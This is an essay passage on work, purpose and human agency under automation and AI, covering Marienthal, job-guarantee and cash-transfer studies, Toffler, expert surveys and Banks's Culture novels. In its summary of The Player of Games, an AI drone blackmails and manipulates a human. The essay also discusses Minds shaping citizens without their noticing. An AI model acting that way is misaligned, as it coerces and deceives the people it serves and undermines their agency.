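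Harari expects that a rich society could feed its "useless class", so he worries more about how these people would stay sane. He suggested that many might fill their days with drugs and computer games. He also thinks they would lose political importance and bargaining power, because governments would no longer need them as workers or soldiers.

In a 2017 Guardian essay, *The Meaning of Life in a World Without Work*, Yuval Noah Harari offered a more hopeful example. Many ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel never take jobs and study scripture instead, living on government subsidies and their wives' earnings. They are poor, but he reports that in survey after survey they are more satisfied with their lives than any other group in the country.

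If these surveys are right, people do not need paid work to have a purpose. But the men have nearly everything else that a job provides, including set hours, companions, a demanding task and a community that honours them for it. Their fellow citizens do the work that supports them. The displaced people of Ilium's Homestead district, by contrast, have television and a pothole to repair.

### Marienthal

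The classic evidence that people lose their purpose when they lose their work comes from Marienthal, a village about twenty miles southeast of Vienna that grew up around a textile factory. The factory closed in stages between mid-1929 and early 1930, and *Marienthal* (1933), by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes what happened to the villagers afterwards.

About ten psychologists worked in the village on and off from late 1931, and one lived there for six weeks. Their rule was that nobody would come merely as a reporter, so they handed out clothes, taught pattern design and gymnastics, and arranged free medical consultations. They learnt how people were living through this work. They kept files on all 478 families, took down 62 life histories, and asked 80 people to record how they had spent a day. They also timed pedestrians from behind a window.

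The researchers found that free time was a "tragic gift" to the unemployed, although workers had long fought for more leisure. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reports that library loans fell by half, even though the villagers had more time to read. People resigned from political organisations that had stopped charging a subscription. Almost two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice while walking along the short main street, and 88 men out of 100 were not wearing a watch. One man of 33 wrote on his time sheet, for the hour from ten to eleven, "In the meantime midday comes around."

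The researchers knew 100 families well enough to classify them. Sixteen were "unbroken", meaning that they still had plans and kept looking for work. Forty-eight were "resigned"; they kept the house in order and looked after the children but had no plans or hopes. Another 11 were in despair, and 25 were apathetic and had stopped looking after the household. These were the neediest families in the village, so the sample overstates the damage. For the whole village, the researchers estimated that 23% were unbroken, 70% resigned and 7% broken, a category that combined the despairing and the apathetic.

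The resigned families sometimes seemed fairly content. Jahoda and colleagues counted a feeling of relative well-being among the signs of resignation, because people had reduced their wants to what they could get. Even Marienthal's schoolchildren, writing about what they wanted for Christmas, asked for presents worth 12 schillings on average, while children from nearby villages asked for presents worth 36. A survey that asked only whether people were satisfied might have missed much of this resignation.

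Almost forty years later, in the foreword to the English edition of *Marienthal*, Lazarsfeld admitted that the sampling had probably never been very good and that the team had chosen its categories by intuition. Sixty people, most of them under forty, had also left before the study, so the village had probably lost many of its most energetic people. The number of people out of work is also uncertain. Lazarsfeld wrote in 1932 that only 80 of the 1,500 inhabitants had jobs, whereas the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study* puts unemployment at about half the workers, with three-quarters of families affected.

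The researchers had political commitments too. Clavey (2019) traces the study to the distinctive Marxism of interwar Austria, where socialists argued about what the working class might become. That gave them a reason to present unemployment as ruinous. But they had little reason to invent the resignation they described in Marienthal, where unemployed workers played cards, because many on the left expected mass unemployment to make workers revolt.

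### What a job supplies besides pay

The women of Marienthal had lost the same factory jobs as the men, but they kept a daily routine, cooking, washing and patching clothes from morning to night. Jahoda and colleagues concluded that they were "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". This fits Vonnegut's idea that being needed matters more than having a job.

Yet most of the women wanted to go back to the factory. They knew that their lives were physically easier now, because they had often done the housework late at night when they had factory jobs. Housework gave them tasks and a timetable but little company. One 29-year-old said that she wanted to return not only for the money, since a person alone within four walls "isn't really alive".

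Jahoda later turned observations like these into a general account of what employment does for people. Its obvious purpose is to pay them. But she argued, in a passage from 1982 that Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, quote, that people also have deep needs for:

- a structure to their time,
- contact with people beyond the household,
- a part in some collective effort where they feel useful,
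- a recognised place in society,
- regular activity.

Most jobs meet these needs as a side effect, even when the work is dull and the boss unpleasant. A church or choir can meet some of them, but Jahoda thought few other institutions met all of them at once, and none with the same force, because people have to earn a living. Someone who feels low may skip choir practice but will usually still go to work.

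If work helps people mainly through its routines, as this account holds, even make-work might do some good, an implication Vonnegut would have disliked. Jahoda accepted it. When she returned to Marienthal in late 1933, a government she detested was pushing the unemployed into a labour service, but she defended the scheme because she believed only work of some kind could counter their resignation. In his foreword, Lazarsfeld praised the American work programmes of the 1930s for giving people tasks while Austria left its unemployed destitute and idle. The Reeks and Wrecks have a timetable, colleagues and activity, but they know that nobody would miss their work.

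### Giving the jobs back

From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service in Lower Austria offered a guaranteed job to everyone in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. Some people took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they looked after children, tended public gardens, renovated furniture or refurbished the local museum. All of them earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation. Taking the job was voluntary, and nobody who got an offer after the preparatory training turned it down.

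Kasy and Lehner, who helped to design the trial, matched the first 62 participants in pairs and chose one of each pair at random to start four months early. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early group had begun work. Monthly income was €1,280 in the early group and €888 in the other. The table shows other results, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The last column gives the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the programme had made no difference.

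| Measure | Early group | Waiting group | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 2.9% |
| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.58 | 3.3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 5.7% |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12.3% |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 15.7% |
| Structure of time | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17.3% |

All the gaps favour those with jobs, but the smallest are in collective purpose and the structure of time, the two measures closest to what the men of Marienthal had lost. These two gaps could easily be due to chance. Only about 43 people answered most of the questions, so the survey could miss real but modest effects. The percentages count only gaps in favour of those with jobs. A stricter test that also allowed for jobs doing harm would roughly double the percentages, and the gap in well-being would then just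 miss the usual 5% standard.

Kasy and Lehner emphasise an overall index of the benefits of work, which rose clearly. The index combines Jahoda's five needs with freedom from financial strain, and the financial part alone accounts for nearly a third of the rise. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from working and how much from having €392 more a month, because no group received the money without the job.

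People still waiting for their jobs reported higher well-being, status and social inclusion than similar unemployed people in other towns. This is easier to explain by expectation than by money or routine, because they had not started work or earned anything extra but knew they would have a job. Only about a third of the people in the other towns answered the survey, and those who did may not be typical. Surveys a year later suggested that most of the benefits had lasted.

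### Money without work

Lottery winners are the opposite case, because they can afford to stop working and nobody has rejected them. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao (2004), in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, surveyed 117 winners and found that about 85% had kept working in some form. Those who had won more, or for whom work had mattered less, were more likely to quit. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied Swedish lotteries and found that winners' annual earnings fell by about 1% of the prize. Someone who won $100,000 would therefore earn roughly $1,000 less a year, about the equivalent of taking a few extra days off.

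Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than those who had won little or nothing, and the difference did not fade with time, so unearned money does not seem to have made their lives feel empty. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller and less certain. A much-cited 1978 study found American lottery winners no happier than their neighbours, but it included only 22 winners.

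The largest recent American test of regular payments is *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund the study. The people receiving $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be employed and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Their leisure time increased more than any other use of their time. They didn't find better jobs, and only the younger ones showed any sign of studying more.

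The same team found that the payments reduced stress and mental distress in the first year, but that the improvement had disappeared by the second. This is disappointing for anyone who expects cash alone to give people a sense of purpose. It is also weak evidence for Vonnegut's fear, because hardly anyone gave up work. Like the lottery winners, the recipients lived among others who worked, and most had jobs themselves. More of them might have quit if the payments had been permanent. None of these studies shows what happens when a whole society stops needing its workers.

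### Poverty and shame

Studies of the unemployed have a different problem, because losing a job usually brings poverty and shame as well as idleness. In Marienthal, family income fell to about a quarter of what it had been. When a dog disappeared, its owner often didn't report it, because someone had probably eaten it. Relief payments shrank the longer people were out of work. Lazarsfeld reported that unbroken families had an average monthly income of 34 schillings, resigned families 30 and broken families 23. He read the figures as a warning that people would collapse as their money ran out. If he was right, hunger caused much of the apathy that later writers blame on idleness. But despair could also have made some families poorer, since someone who has given up is unlikely to find odd jobs.

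An experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh separated the effect of work from the effect of income, which the Austrian trial could not do. Hussam and colleagues (2022), whom Kasy and Lehner cite, gave some Rohingya refugees weekly cash and others simple work that paid the same amount. The workers' psychological well-being improved more than that of the refugees who only received cash. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to go on working for a while without pay. This is the best evidence that work provides something money does not. But the refugees had very little else to do and few other ways to earn respect, so work may have mattered more to them than it would to people with more options.

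The effect of shame is harder to separate from that of idleness, but comparing unemployment with retirement helps. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb followed people in Germany who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became markedly more satisfied with their lives. The most likely explanation is that retirees, unlike the unemployed, are not expected to work. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt British people less when others around them, such as their partners, were also out of work.

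Much of the misery of unemployment probably comes from breaking a rule that everyone else still follows. If machines did nearly all the work, that rule might disappear, and most people might feel much as pensioners do now. Marienthal shows that being out of work together does not prevent misery when people are also poor. Nobody has observed a whole population with plenty of money, no jobs and no shame about not working. Philosophers who write about abundance have proposed ways to live in such a society, but these have not been tested.

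Vonnegut gives the displaced workers of Ilium material security but doesn't remove the shame of being out of work. Everyone's test scores are known, the engineers live across the river, and Proteus's wife Anita hates the displaced because she knows she would be one of them if she hadn't married him. Their unhappiness might come from having nothing useful to do, or from living next to people who think they are stupid. Like most research on the unemployed, the novel therefore doesn't separate the effects of losing work from the effects of being looked down on.

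### What AI has done to jobs so far

By late 2026, AI had not produced anything like Harari's useless class. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) finds no general loss of jobs, but it reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. AI may not be the only cause. The software industry, for example, hired heavily in the early 2020s and then cut back. Most firms have also yet to adopt AI, though the share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing Workers for an Uncertain AI Future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026).

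If AI does account for the gap, some people may never get the first job in which they would have learnt a trade, whereas Rudy Hertz had a trade and lost it. There is a small warning in Marienthal, where apprentices wrote detailed plans for their careers, while young people without work wrote about the coming of socialism and had nothing to say about their own future.

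## Toffler's "Future Shock" and later forecasts of human control

Eighteen years after *Player Piano*, whose displaced workers have too little to decide, the American journalist Alvin Toffler described people with too much to decide. His *Future Shock* (1970) argued that technology was changing society faster than people could adapt, and that those who fell behind would become unable to deal rationally with their surroundings. Toffler's people lose their agency because nothing around them stays the same for long enough, whereas Forster's underground people lose theirs by growing comfortable.

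### A disease of change

Toffler modelled "future shock" on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a country where yes may mean no and a fixed price is negotiable. People with future shock feel the same confusion in their own society. Toffler defined future shock as the physical and mental distress caused by overloading a person's capacity to adapt and make decisions. He blamed the speed of change more than its direction, and thought even welcome changes could harm people if they came too fast.

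Toffler thought that every animal copes best with a moderate amount of stimulation, and his evidence on overstimulation came from extreme situations. During the Second World War, a soldier fighting behind Japanese lines in Burma fell asleep under machine-gun fire, and investigators concluded that he was apathetic as well as tired. When a tornado hit Waco, Texas, in 1953, a girl climbed into a wrecked music shop, calmly bought a record and walked out while debris was still flying. In Toffler's account, soldiers, disaster victims and bewildered travellers all became confused, then anxious and irritable, and finally apathetic.

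The soldier and the girl were in danger of dying, unlike most people who live through rapid social change. The traveller is a fairer comparison, but everything is strange to her at once. Someone at home may get a new boss one month and a new telephone the next, while her language and most of her friends stay the same.

Toffler also drew on laboratory work. He asks the reader to imagine a factory worker who must press a button whenever a red block passes on a conveyor belt. The worker's mind wanders if the belt is slow, but if it is too fast he makes mistakes, loses his temper and eventually gives up. The task gets harder if he has to watch for a pattern of colours and choose among several buttons. Psychologists had found in such experiments that every task has a speed beyond which people cannot do it, usually because of mental rather than physical limits. Toffler called the result information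 overload.

Toffler added a further strain, decision stress. A commuter who boards the 8:05 every morning hardly decides anything, but deciding whether to accept a new job takes much more thought. People need a mix of routine and unfamiliar decisions, because a life of pure routine is dull and one without any is exhausting. Toffler argued that rapid change upsets this balance. It makes decisions less familiar, so people need more time to make them, but it also presses them to decide quickly. He thought this conflict "subverts the power of the individual to make sensible, competent decisions".

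Toffler is therefore describing people who lose control because they first lose ability. His harried commuter gets worse at making decisions because there are too many to make each day, whereas a pilot who relies on autopilot forgets how to fly from lack of practice. The commuter might recover after a quiet month, so this damage should be easier to reverse than the pilot's, unless the pace never slows.

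The laboratory evidence is sound within its limits, but pressing buttons is very different from choosing a career. Taking half a second longer to react to eight coloured lights than to two does not show that a person has lost control of her life. Toffler conceded that nobody yet knew what overload was doing to the mental health of whole societies. He also cited the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who had devised a scale to score how much change a person had recently been through and had linked change to illness. But a widow may fall ill because she has lost her husband, whatever the pace of change around her.

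Toffler's list of symptoms is another weakness. Some victims deny that anything is changing. Others keep up only in their own profession, cling to old habits, or seize on one idea that seems to explain the whole world. Some withdraw completely, like the young Americans living in caves on Crete who said nothing when a reporter told them that Robert Kennedy had been killed. With so many symptoms, almost anyone could count as a victim, and he gives no clear way to recognise a person who is free of the disease.

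### More choice and less freedom

Many critics in the 1960s expected technology to make everyone alike. Toffler quotes the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote that "the human being is no longer in any sense the agent of choice". Toffler thought this was plainly wrong, and his twelfth chapter explains why. Early factories could make goods cheaply only by making millions of identical ones. A computer-controlled machine can switch to a different model with a change of program, so variety soon costs little more than uniformity.

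Toffler's examples came mostly from shops. The number of soaps and detergents on American shelves rose from 65 in 1950 to 200 in 1963, and one computer expert had counted 25 million possible versions of a single sports car. Toffler reported similar growth in the variety of books, magazines and films, and he expected technology to keep expanding people's choices and freedom.

But Toffler ended the chapter by warning that choice can become so complicated and costly that it turns into its opposite. He called this "overchoice", the point at which the trouble of choosing cancels the benefit of variety. When he tried to buy a car, he found that learning about the options took days.

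In the fourteenth chapter Toffler applied the idea to whole ways of life. He suggested people join a subculture partly to avoid having to choose. Someone who takes up the motorcyclist's style can ignore hundreds of kinds of gloves and consider only the few a motorcyclist would wear. If he tires of motorcycling, all those choices open up again, and for a while he is both very free and very lost. Toffler expected people to spend more of their lives in this state, because subcultures would come and go faster.

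Toffler expected technology to multiply people's choices, and he feared that they would be unable to use them all. He admitted that this was a problem for the fortunate, since most people in the world still had very few options. His argument against Ellul also proves less than he thought, because agency involves affecting what happens, and a shopper who can pick from 200 detergents may have no say over the factory that pollutes her river.

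Toffler discussed OLIVER, a personal computer program that computer scientists were trying to build and that might relieve the burden of choosing. It would pay its owner's rent and order flowers for his wife's birthday. A more advanced version would work out his values from his words and choices, make larger decisions for him, and might even attend meetings in his place. This is close to what AI companies now call an agent.

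Toffler asked who should have an OLIVER and on what terms, but in that passage he did not ask whether its owners might lose the habit of deciding. People with too many decisions have good reason to delegate them, so overload could lead to the same dependence that other writers expected from comfort. An owner who had left his charitable giving to OLIVER for twenty years might find it hard to say which causes he cared about.

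### Screening machines and consulting citizens

Toffler wanted societies to choose their inventions deliberately, because he believed that "so far as much technology is concerned, no one is in charge". He did not want to halt technology. He pointed out that in a state of nature infants die for lack of basic medicine, and he thought that turning back would condemn billions of people to poverty.

In the nineteenth chapter of "Future Shock", Toffler proposed testing new technologies before releasing them. People should first look for harm to the environment, he wrote, including harm that appears far away or years later. They should then try to foresee how the technology will affect society, culture and people's minds, if possible by trying it out on volunteers or in a limited area. If serious damage seems likely, they should block the technology. He wanted a "technology ombudsman" to be part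 of this screening.

Small trials would catch some problems, such as a drug that makes its users apathetic, but would miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone has the invention. Toffler's example of a technology with large social effects was the car, which people believed had changed the shape of cities and loosened family ties. A trial in one village could not have revealed these effects.

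The final chapter adds "anticipatory democracy", in which citizens would meet in "social futures assemblies" to discuss long-term goals, and the government would track social progress as carefully as it tracks the economy. Organisers in Hawaii tried this, according to the futures scholar Richard Slaughter in *From future shock to social foresight*. They asked citizens which futures they expected and which they wanted, turned the answers into scenarios, and put them on television for viewers to vote on. But Toffler thought people already had too many unfamiliar decisions to make, and his "continuing plebiscite on the future" would give them more.

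### Toffler's record

Toffler wrote in his introduction that "no serious futurist deals in 'predictions'". He asked readers to imagine "probably" or "in my opinion" before every "will", and compared himself to medieval mapmakers, whose inaccurate maps still helped explorers. These caveats fairly excuse a wrong date, but his central claim was about the present. He said that future shock was already "a real sickness" with growing numbers of victims, and he needed evidence for that in 1970.

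Toffler's forecasts were partly right. He described a system that would store a reader's interests in a computer and search newspapers, magazines and films for matching material, so that no two readers would get the same newspaper. Today's recommender systems do roughly this. He also correctly predicted that many couples would live together before marrying. But he wrote that degrees, majors and credits would be in ruins long before 2000, and universities still use all of them. He may have expected institutions to change as fast as machines. If institutions change more slowly, more of people's lives stays familiar, and mass breakdown is less likely.

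The critic Ted Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* (2023) argues that Toffler got the main point backwards and that devices numb people. Gioia says Toffler should have called his book "Future Couch Potato". In his account, people stare happily at their phones while algorithms show them much the same things as the day before, which he calls "information underload". He adds that culture has almost stopped changing, since film studios keep making sequels and the stars of the 1970s still sell records.

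Gioia's complaint that Toffler said little about social upheaval is unfair, because *Future Shock* has long passages on marriage, student revolts and subcultures. His main objection is stronger, because people distressed by too much novelty would be unlikely to carry phones, the source of that novelty, everywhere they go.

One reader replied to Gioia's essay with the good point that people in shock often go numb, as they do after a car accident. Toffler would have agreed, since he regarded apathy as the last stage of overload. But this makes the theory harder to test, because frantic and placid people now both count as evidence for it.

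Gioia and Toffler may each have part of the explanation. A person faced with millions of videos has too much to choose from, and a program that picks the next one solves that problem. The narrow supply that Gioia dislikes could therefore be a remedy for overchoice. Or people may just enjoy their phones, and would stare at them as much even if they had no decisions to escape from. Researchers could test this by comparing how much people scroll after days of hard decisions and after quiet days, but neither Gioia nor his reader offers such evidence.

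Slaughter makes a deeper criticism, that Toffler treated change as an outside force, like the weather, and blamed "technology" rather than the organisations that develop and sell it. This left individuals to cope with changes that other people had made, without telling them whom to challenge. Slaughter also says that *Future Shock* does not discuss meaninglessness or lack of purpose. This is nearly right. Toffler does discuss people who no longer know who they are, but he attributes this to having too many possible selves.

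Toffler had considered the view that a ruling class was in control, but thought a lack of control was the greater danger. The two positions are compatible, because each company can control its own product while nobody controls the combined effect of all the products, but they suggest different remedies. Better forecasting would help a society drifting by accident, but it would not stop a company that profits from the harm. Slaughter thinks Toffler overlooked how hard it is for ordinary people to intervene, and contrasts the power of his vision with its "poverty of means".

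### What 540 experts expected

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would be designed so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 people who responded, 56% answered no and 44% yes, according to *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023).

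Respondents who answered "no" did not necessarily expect people to lose control. They might have thought that people would control these decisions with some difficulty, or would easily control slightly fewer than half of them. Many respondents also said the effects would be both good and bad, although the question allowed only two answers.

The respondents who expected little control gave three main reasons. The most common was that the companies and governments that run these systems have little to gain by giving control away. Others said that people prefer convenience and rarely use the control they already have. A third group thought the systems would be too complex for users to direct.

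The second reason does not quite answer the question. Paul Jones, a retired professor of information science, observed that people can override the default settings of a search engine but almost never do. If so, users have declined control that the designers allowed them. The canvass cannot show whether they are making a sensible choice about where to spend their attention or have stopped noticing that there is a choice.

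The first reason fits Slaughter's view, and some respondents took it further. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University expected people to ask "which humans are in control" rather than whether humans are. In another comment published by the Pew Research Center, Andrew Nachison, who works for a group that campaigns for fair lending, pointed out that transparency is not the same as agency. New laws might let an applicant see exactly how a program turned down her mortgage, but she still could not change the decision.

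Some experts, by contrast, believed that people would regulate AI as they had regulated earlier technologies. Marc Rotenberg, who runs an AI policy centre, predicted that governments would set high standards of human oversight and shut down systems that did not meet them. Others expected companies to protect their customers' control to avoid losing business. This is plausible where customers can easily leave, as a dissatisfied chatbot user can, but much less so for the mortgage applicant, because the program's customer is the bank.

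The split is weak evidence of what experts in general believed. Anderson and Rainie call their canvass nonscientific because they invited people from a database and anyone could decline. A random sample of 540 would give the 56% figure a margin of error of about four points, but nobody can calculate the error for this sample. The reasons respondents gave are more useful than the percentages, since readers can judge a reason without knowing how many people share it.

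### Newer results from Elon

Elon's researchers continued the series in early 2025, asking more than 300 experts how AI would affect twelve human traits by 2035. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025) reports that the experts expected mostly harm to nine of the traits, including people's sense of agency, sense of identity and purpose, and confidence in their own abilities. Some hoped that AI would improve curiosity, creativity and decision-making. People might make better decisions with AI and still feel less in control of them.

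Six months later the researchers asked the public the same questions. SSRS's *Public views on being human in 2035* describes a probability-based survey of 1,005 American adults, so its percentages, unlike those of the canvasses, can be generalized to the population. According to Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*, 49% expected AI's effect on agency to be mainly negative and 11% mainly positive. The figures for identity, meaning and purpose were 42% and 9%. The public was gloomier than the experts, but the gap may partly reflect which experts chose to reply.

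For the next canvass, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon invited more than 4,000 experts and received 386 responses, a response rate below 10%. Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger part in people's lives within ten years. Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026) summarises the experts' main worry as a slow loss of human control, with people relying on AI for too many decisions, rather than a sudden disaster. The experts wanted governments, companies and schools to act because, as Toffler had also concluded, individuals could not manage the change alone.

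The futurist Roger Spitz (2026), one of the respondents, warns that "reliance may slip easily into dependence" as algorithms move from finding patterns to recommending what to do. He gives no measurements, and his main illustration is the film comedy *Idiocracy*. Unlike the study by Saeri and colleagues, the Elon canvass had only one round, so it collected opinions without testing them.

In another American survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), nearly two-thirds of adults said AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking. Yet daily users also said they were satisfied with how useful it was to them. The chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed were also pleased with their own gains but doubtful about AI's effect on society.

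People may be judging their own use from experience and everyone else's from the news, in which case their pessimism could be exaggerated. But individual gains can add up to a collective loss, just as a commuter may like having a car and still be right that there are too many cars on the road.

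## Abundance with a purpose: Banks and Bostrom

Most of the writers discussed so far expect people to lose something important once machines can do everything for them. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks disagreed. He invented the Culture, a civilisation that depends completely on its machines, and admired it so much that he told the researcher Jude Roberts (2014) "La Culture: c'est moi". The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since asked what could make life worthwhile if machines did everything better than people. Together they make a strong case that people can depend on machines without losing their purpose.

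### A society run by Minds

Banks began publishing novels about the Culture in 1987 and explained how it works in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), an essay a friend posted to an internet newsgroup for him. About thirty trillion people, descended from several humanoid species, live mainly on Orbitals, huge ring-shaped artificial worlds. Superhuman AIs called Minds run the Orbitals and the starships. Machines too simple to feel anything do the factory work, so the Culture exploits neither people nor conscious machines. It has no money, and any work people do is "indistinguishable from play".

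Most people in the Culture live for three and a half to four centuries. They can change sex, switch off pain and release drugs from their own glands. The Culture has no laws, though a robot called a "slap-drone" follows a murderer for life to make sure he doesn't kill again. Otherwise people may take whatever risks they like, which Williamson's humanoids would never have allowed. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), a Culture woman falls while climbing a mountain and lies in pain for a day.

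Any citizen can also call a vote on any issue, and everyone the result would affect can take part, including the machines. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, a religious empire, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. Those that voted against declared themselves neutral, and many never rejoined. Individuals can leave too, but they lose the Culture's technology.

Each citizen can therefore give up the arrangement, but Banks never suggests that the whole population could live as it does without the Minds. Forster's narrator in "The Machine Stops" approved of civilisation as long as people could take it off like a garment, which individual Culture citizens can do but all thirty trillion together probably can't.

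Banks took the danger of purposelessness seriously. He wrote that people hate to feel exploited "but they also hate to feel useless", and thought a stable civilisation had to balance freedom against the need to contribute. The Culture leaves some supervision of its factories to anyone who would enjoy it. It also has Contact, an organisation that explores the galaxy and interferes in less advanced societies for what the Culture considers their own good. Banks thought that without Contact's good works, people would find merely enjoying themselves "a slightly empty existence".

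This is a large concession from Banks, whose utopia is so attractive. Contact employs only a small fraction of the population, so most citizens feel useful "vicariously", as football supporters feel they have won when their team does. Supporters get real pleasure from this, but most also have jobs and families that need them.

### The man with nothing to bet

*The Player of Games* (1988) is about someone for whom this is not enough. Jernau Morat Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, is bored. He owns a game from a backward planet where people bet on the result to make it important, and he wonders what anyone in the Culture could bet with. A drone, one of the Culture's small intelligent robots, tempts him to cheat for the chance to win a game in a way nobody has before. It records him cheating and blackmails him into accepting a mission for Special Circumstances, Contact's secret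 service.

The mission takes him to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that assigns ranks and chooses its emperor through a vast board game, also called Azad. Gurgeh learns the game during the two-year journey, reaches the final and beats the Emperor, partly by arranging his pieces in the loose, non-hierarchical way the Culture organises itself. The Emperor tries to kill him and dies in the attempt, and the empire collapses. A drone then tells Gurgeh that the Culture had used him to bring the empire down.

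Banks does give his hero a purpose, but Gurgeh finds it outside the Culture, in a place where losing a game can cost a player his body or his life. The reader learns, though Gurgeh never does, that the drone that blackmailed him and the drone that guarded him on the mission were the same agent in disguise. Gurgeh had to play the games himself, so his great achievement was real, but his choice to go was much less so.

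In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, a 2009 essay in The New Atlantis, the critic Alan Jacobs finds longing inside the Culture as well. Gurgeh cheats because he wants to be the best, and only one person can be. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a famous composer gives a concert on an Orbital. Anyone can have a perfect simulation of it, but people want to be there, and the stadium's seats are limited. They begin trading favours for tickets, inviting people they dislike to dinner and even agreeing to go camping with them. Jacobs concludes that no society can get rid of scarcity altogether.

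He means this partly as a criticism of Banks, who presents the end of scarcity as the Culture's great success. It also gives some hope to anyone worried about meaning. If people still want the same seat, prize or lover, they still have something to strive for, however much their machines produce.

### Passengers, pets and parasites

Banks himself raised the best-known objection to the Culture. In his essay, he wrote that starships do not need humans to run them, so humans aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

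Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), a blog post that deliberately reads the novels against their author's intentions, extends this to everyone in the Culture. He notes that the citizens come from several species and vastly outnumber the people on Earth, yet they are oddly alike. None of them seems to be a sociopath, none starts a dangerous cult, and none raises an army of clones, though the technology would allow it. He concludes that the Minds must have shaped their citizens, probably by altering their genes, and that people in the Culture live in "a sugar bowl they don't even realise they are in".

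He treats the novels as reports of real events and refuses to explain anything by the needs of the story. This rules out the simplest reason the citizens seem alike, that a novelist can invent only so many characters. But he is right that the Minds influence people. Banks told Roberts that Marain, the Culture's artificial language, contains "encouragements to think clearly and rationally". In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices Gurgeh's personality changing when he stops speaking it.

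All societies shape their children through language and schooling. In the Culture, however, the machines that do this are far cleverer than the people they shape, who might not notice if the shaping went too far. People's contentment there is therefore weak evidence that they chose their lives, as Vashti's is in Forster's story.

Banks repeated the "pets" phrase to Conyers (2011), in *In conversation with David Conyers*, and gave two replies to it. The first was that people give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do". This does not help much, because a dog does the same for its owner. The second was that machines can do everything better than people "except be human", so people should stop competing and get on with being human. This reply is stronger, because people who don't measure themselves against a Mind have no reason to feel humiliated by one.

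A commenter on *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* defended the Minds on practical grounds. If his life depended on beating the former world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, he would let the chess program Stockfish choose his moves, and he thought a Culture led by humans would have lost the Idiran War. He is surely right about chess, but everyone agrees on what counts as winning a chess game, whereas a society also has to decide what it wants. Asimov's Susan Calvin forgot this when she defended her Machines.

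The best reply is that pets have no such rights. They cannot vote on whether to go to war, or break away as a group if they lose the vote. The reply works better on an Orbital than on a ship, where, according to Banks, even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. Contact also watches people who leave, to stop them from using their advantages to rule a poorer planet.

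Whether the citizens are pets therefore depends on whether the Minds would respect a vote they strongly opposed. Banks can make them respect it because he is writing the story. The Culture shows that people could in principle depend on machines and keep much of their agency if the machines were kind and let them refuse, vote and leave, but it gives no reason to expect such machines.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

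In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. People might then work only fifteen hours a week, and humanity would face what he called its permanent problem of how to use its freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

Keynes dreaded the adjustment to leisure. As a warning, he pointed to rich men's wives, many of whom had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing satisfying to replace them. But most professions were closed to these women, so exclusion, rather than too much leisure, may have made them unhappy.

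Keynes was about right on income but badly wrong on working hours. Bostrom told Greenberg (2024), in *The path to utopia*, that people now work perhaps 25% less than they did when Keynes made his forecast, and that "greed has triumphed over sloth". Much of the extra money goes on things people want because their neighbours have them. If two billionaires both want the largest yacht in the world, no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. Keynes knew that the desire to outdo others might have no limit, but he did not expect it to keep so many people working such long hours.

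Bostrom's question remains relevant even though Keynes's prediction failed. Keynes expected people to choose to stop working, while Bostrom supposes that they have no choice. Someone who wants a bigger yacht will look for paid work, but nobody will hire him if AI does every job better and more cheaply. Studies like those of Marienthal and the lottery winners can examine how people cope with losing their jobs and what they do with money they haven't earned. Bostrom goes on to imagine a world in which people no longer need to do anything.

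### No need to work, and no need to do anything

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have built superintelligent AI safely and share its benefits well. They eventually reach a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort is not needed for paid work or any other practical purpose.

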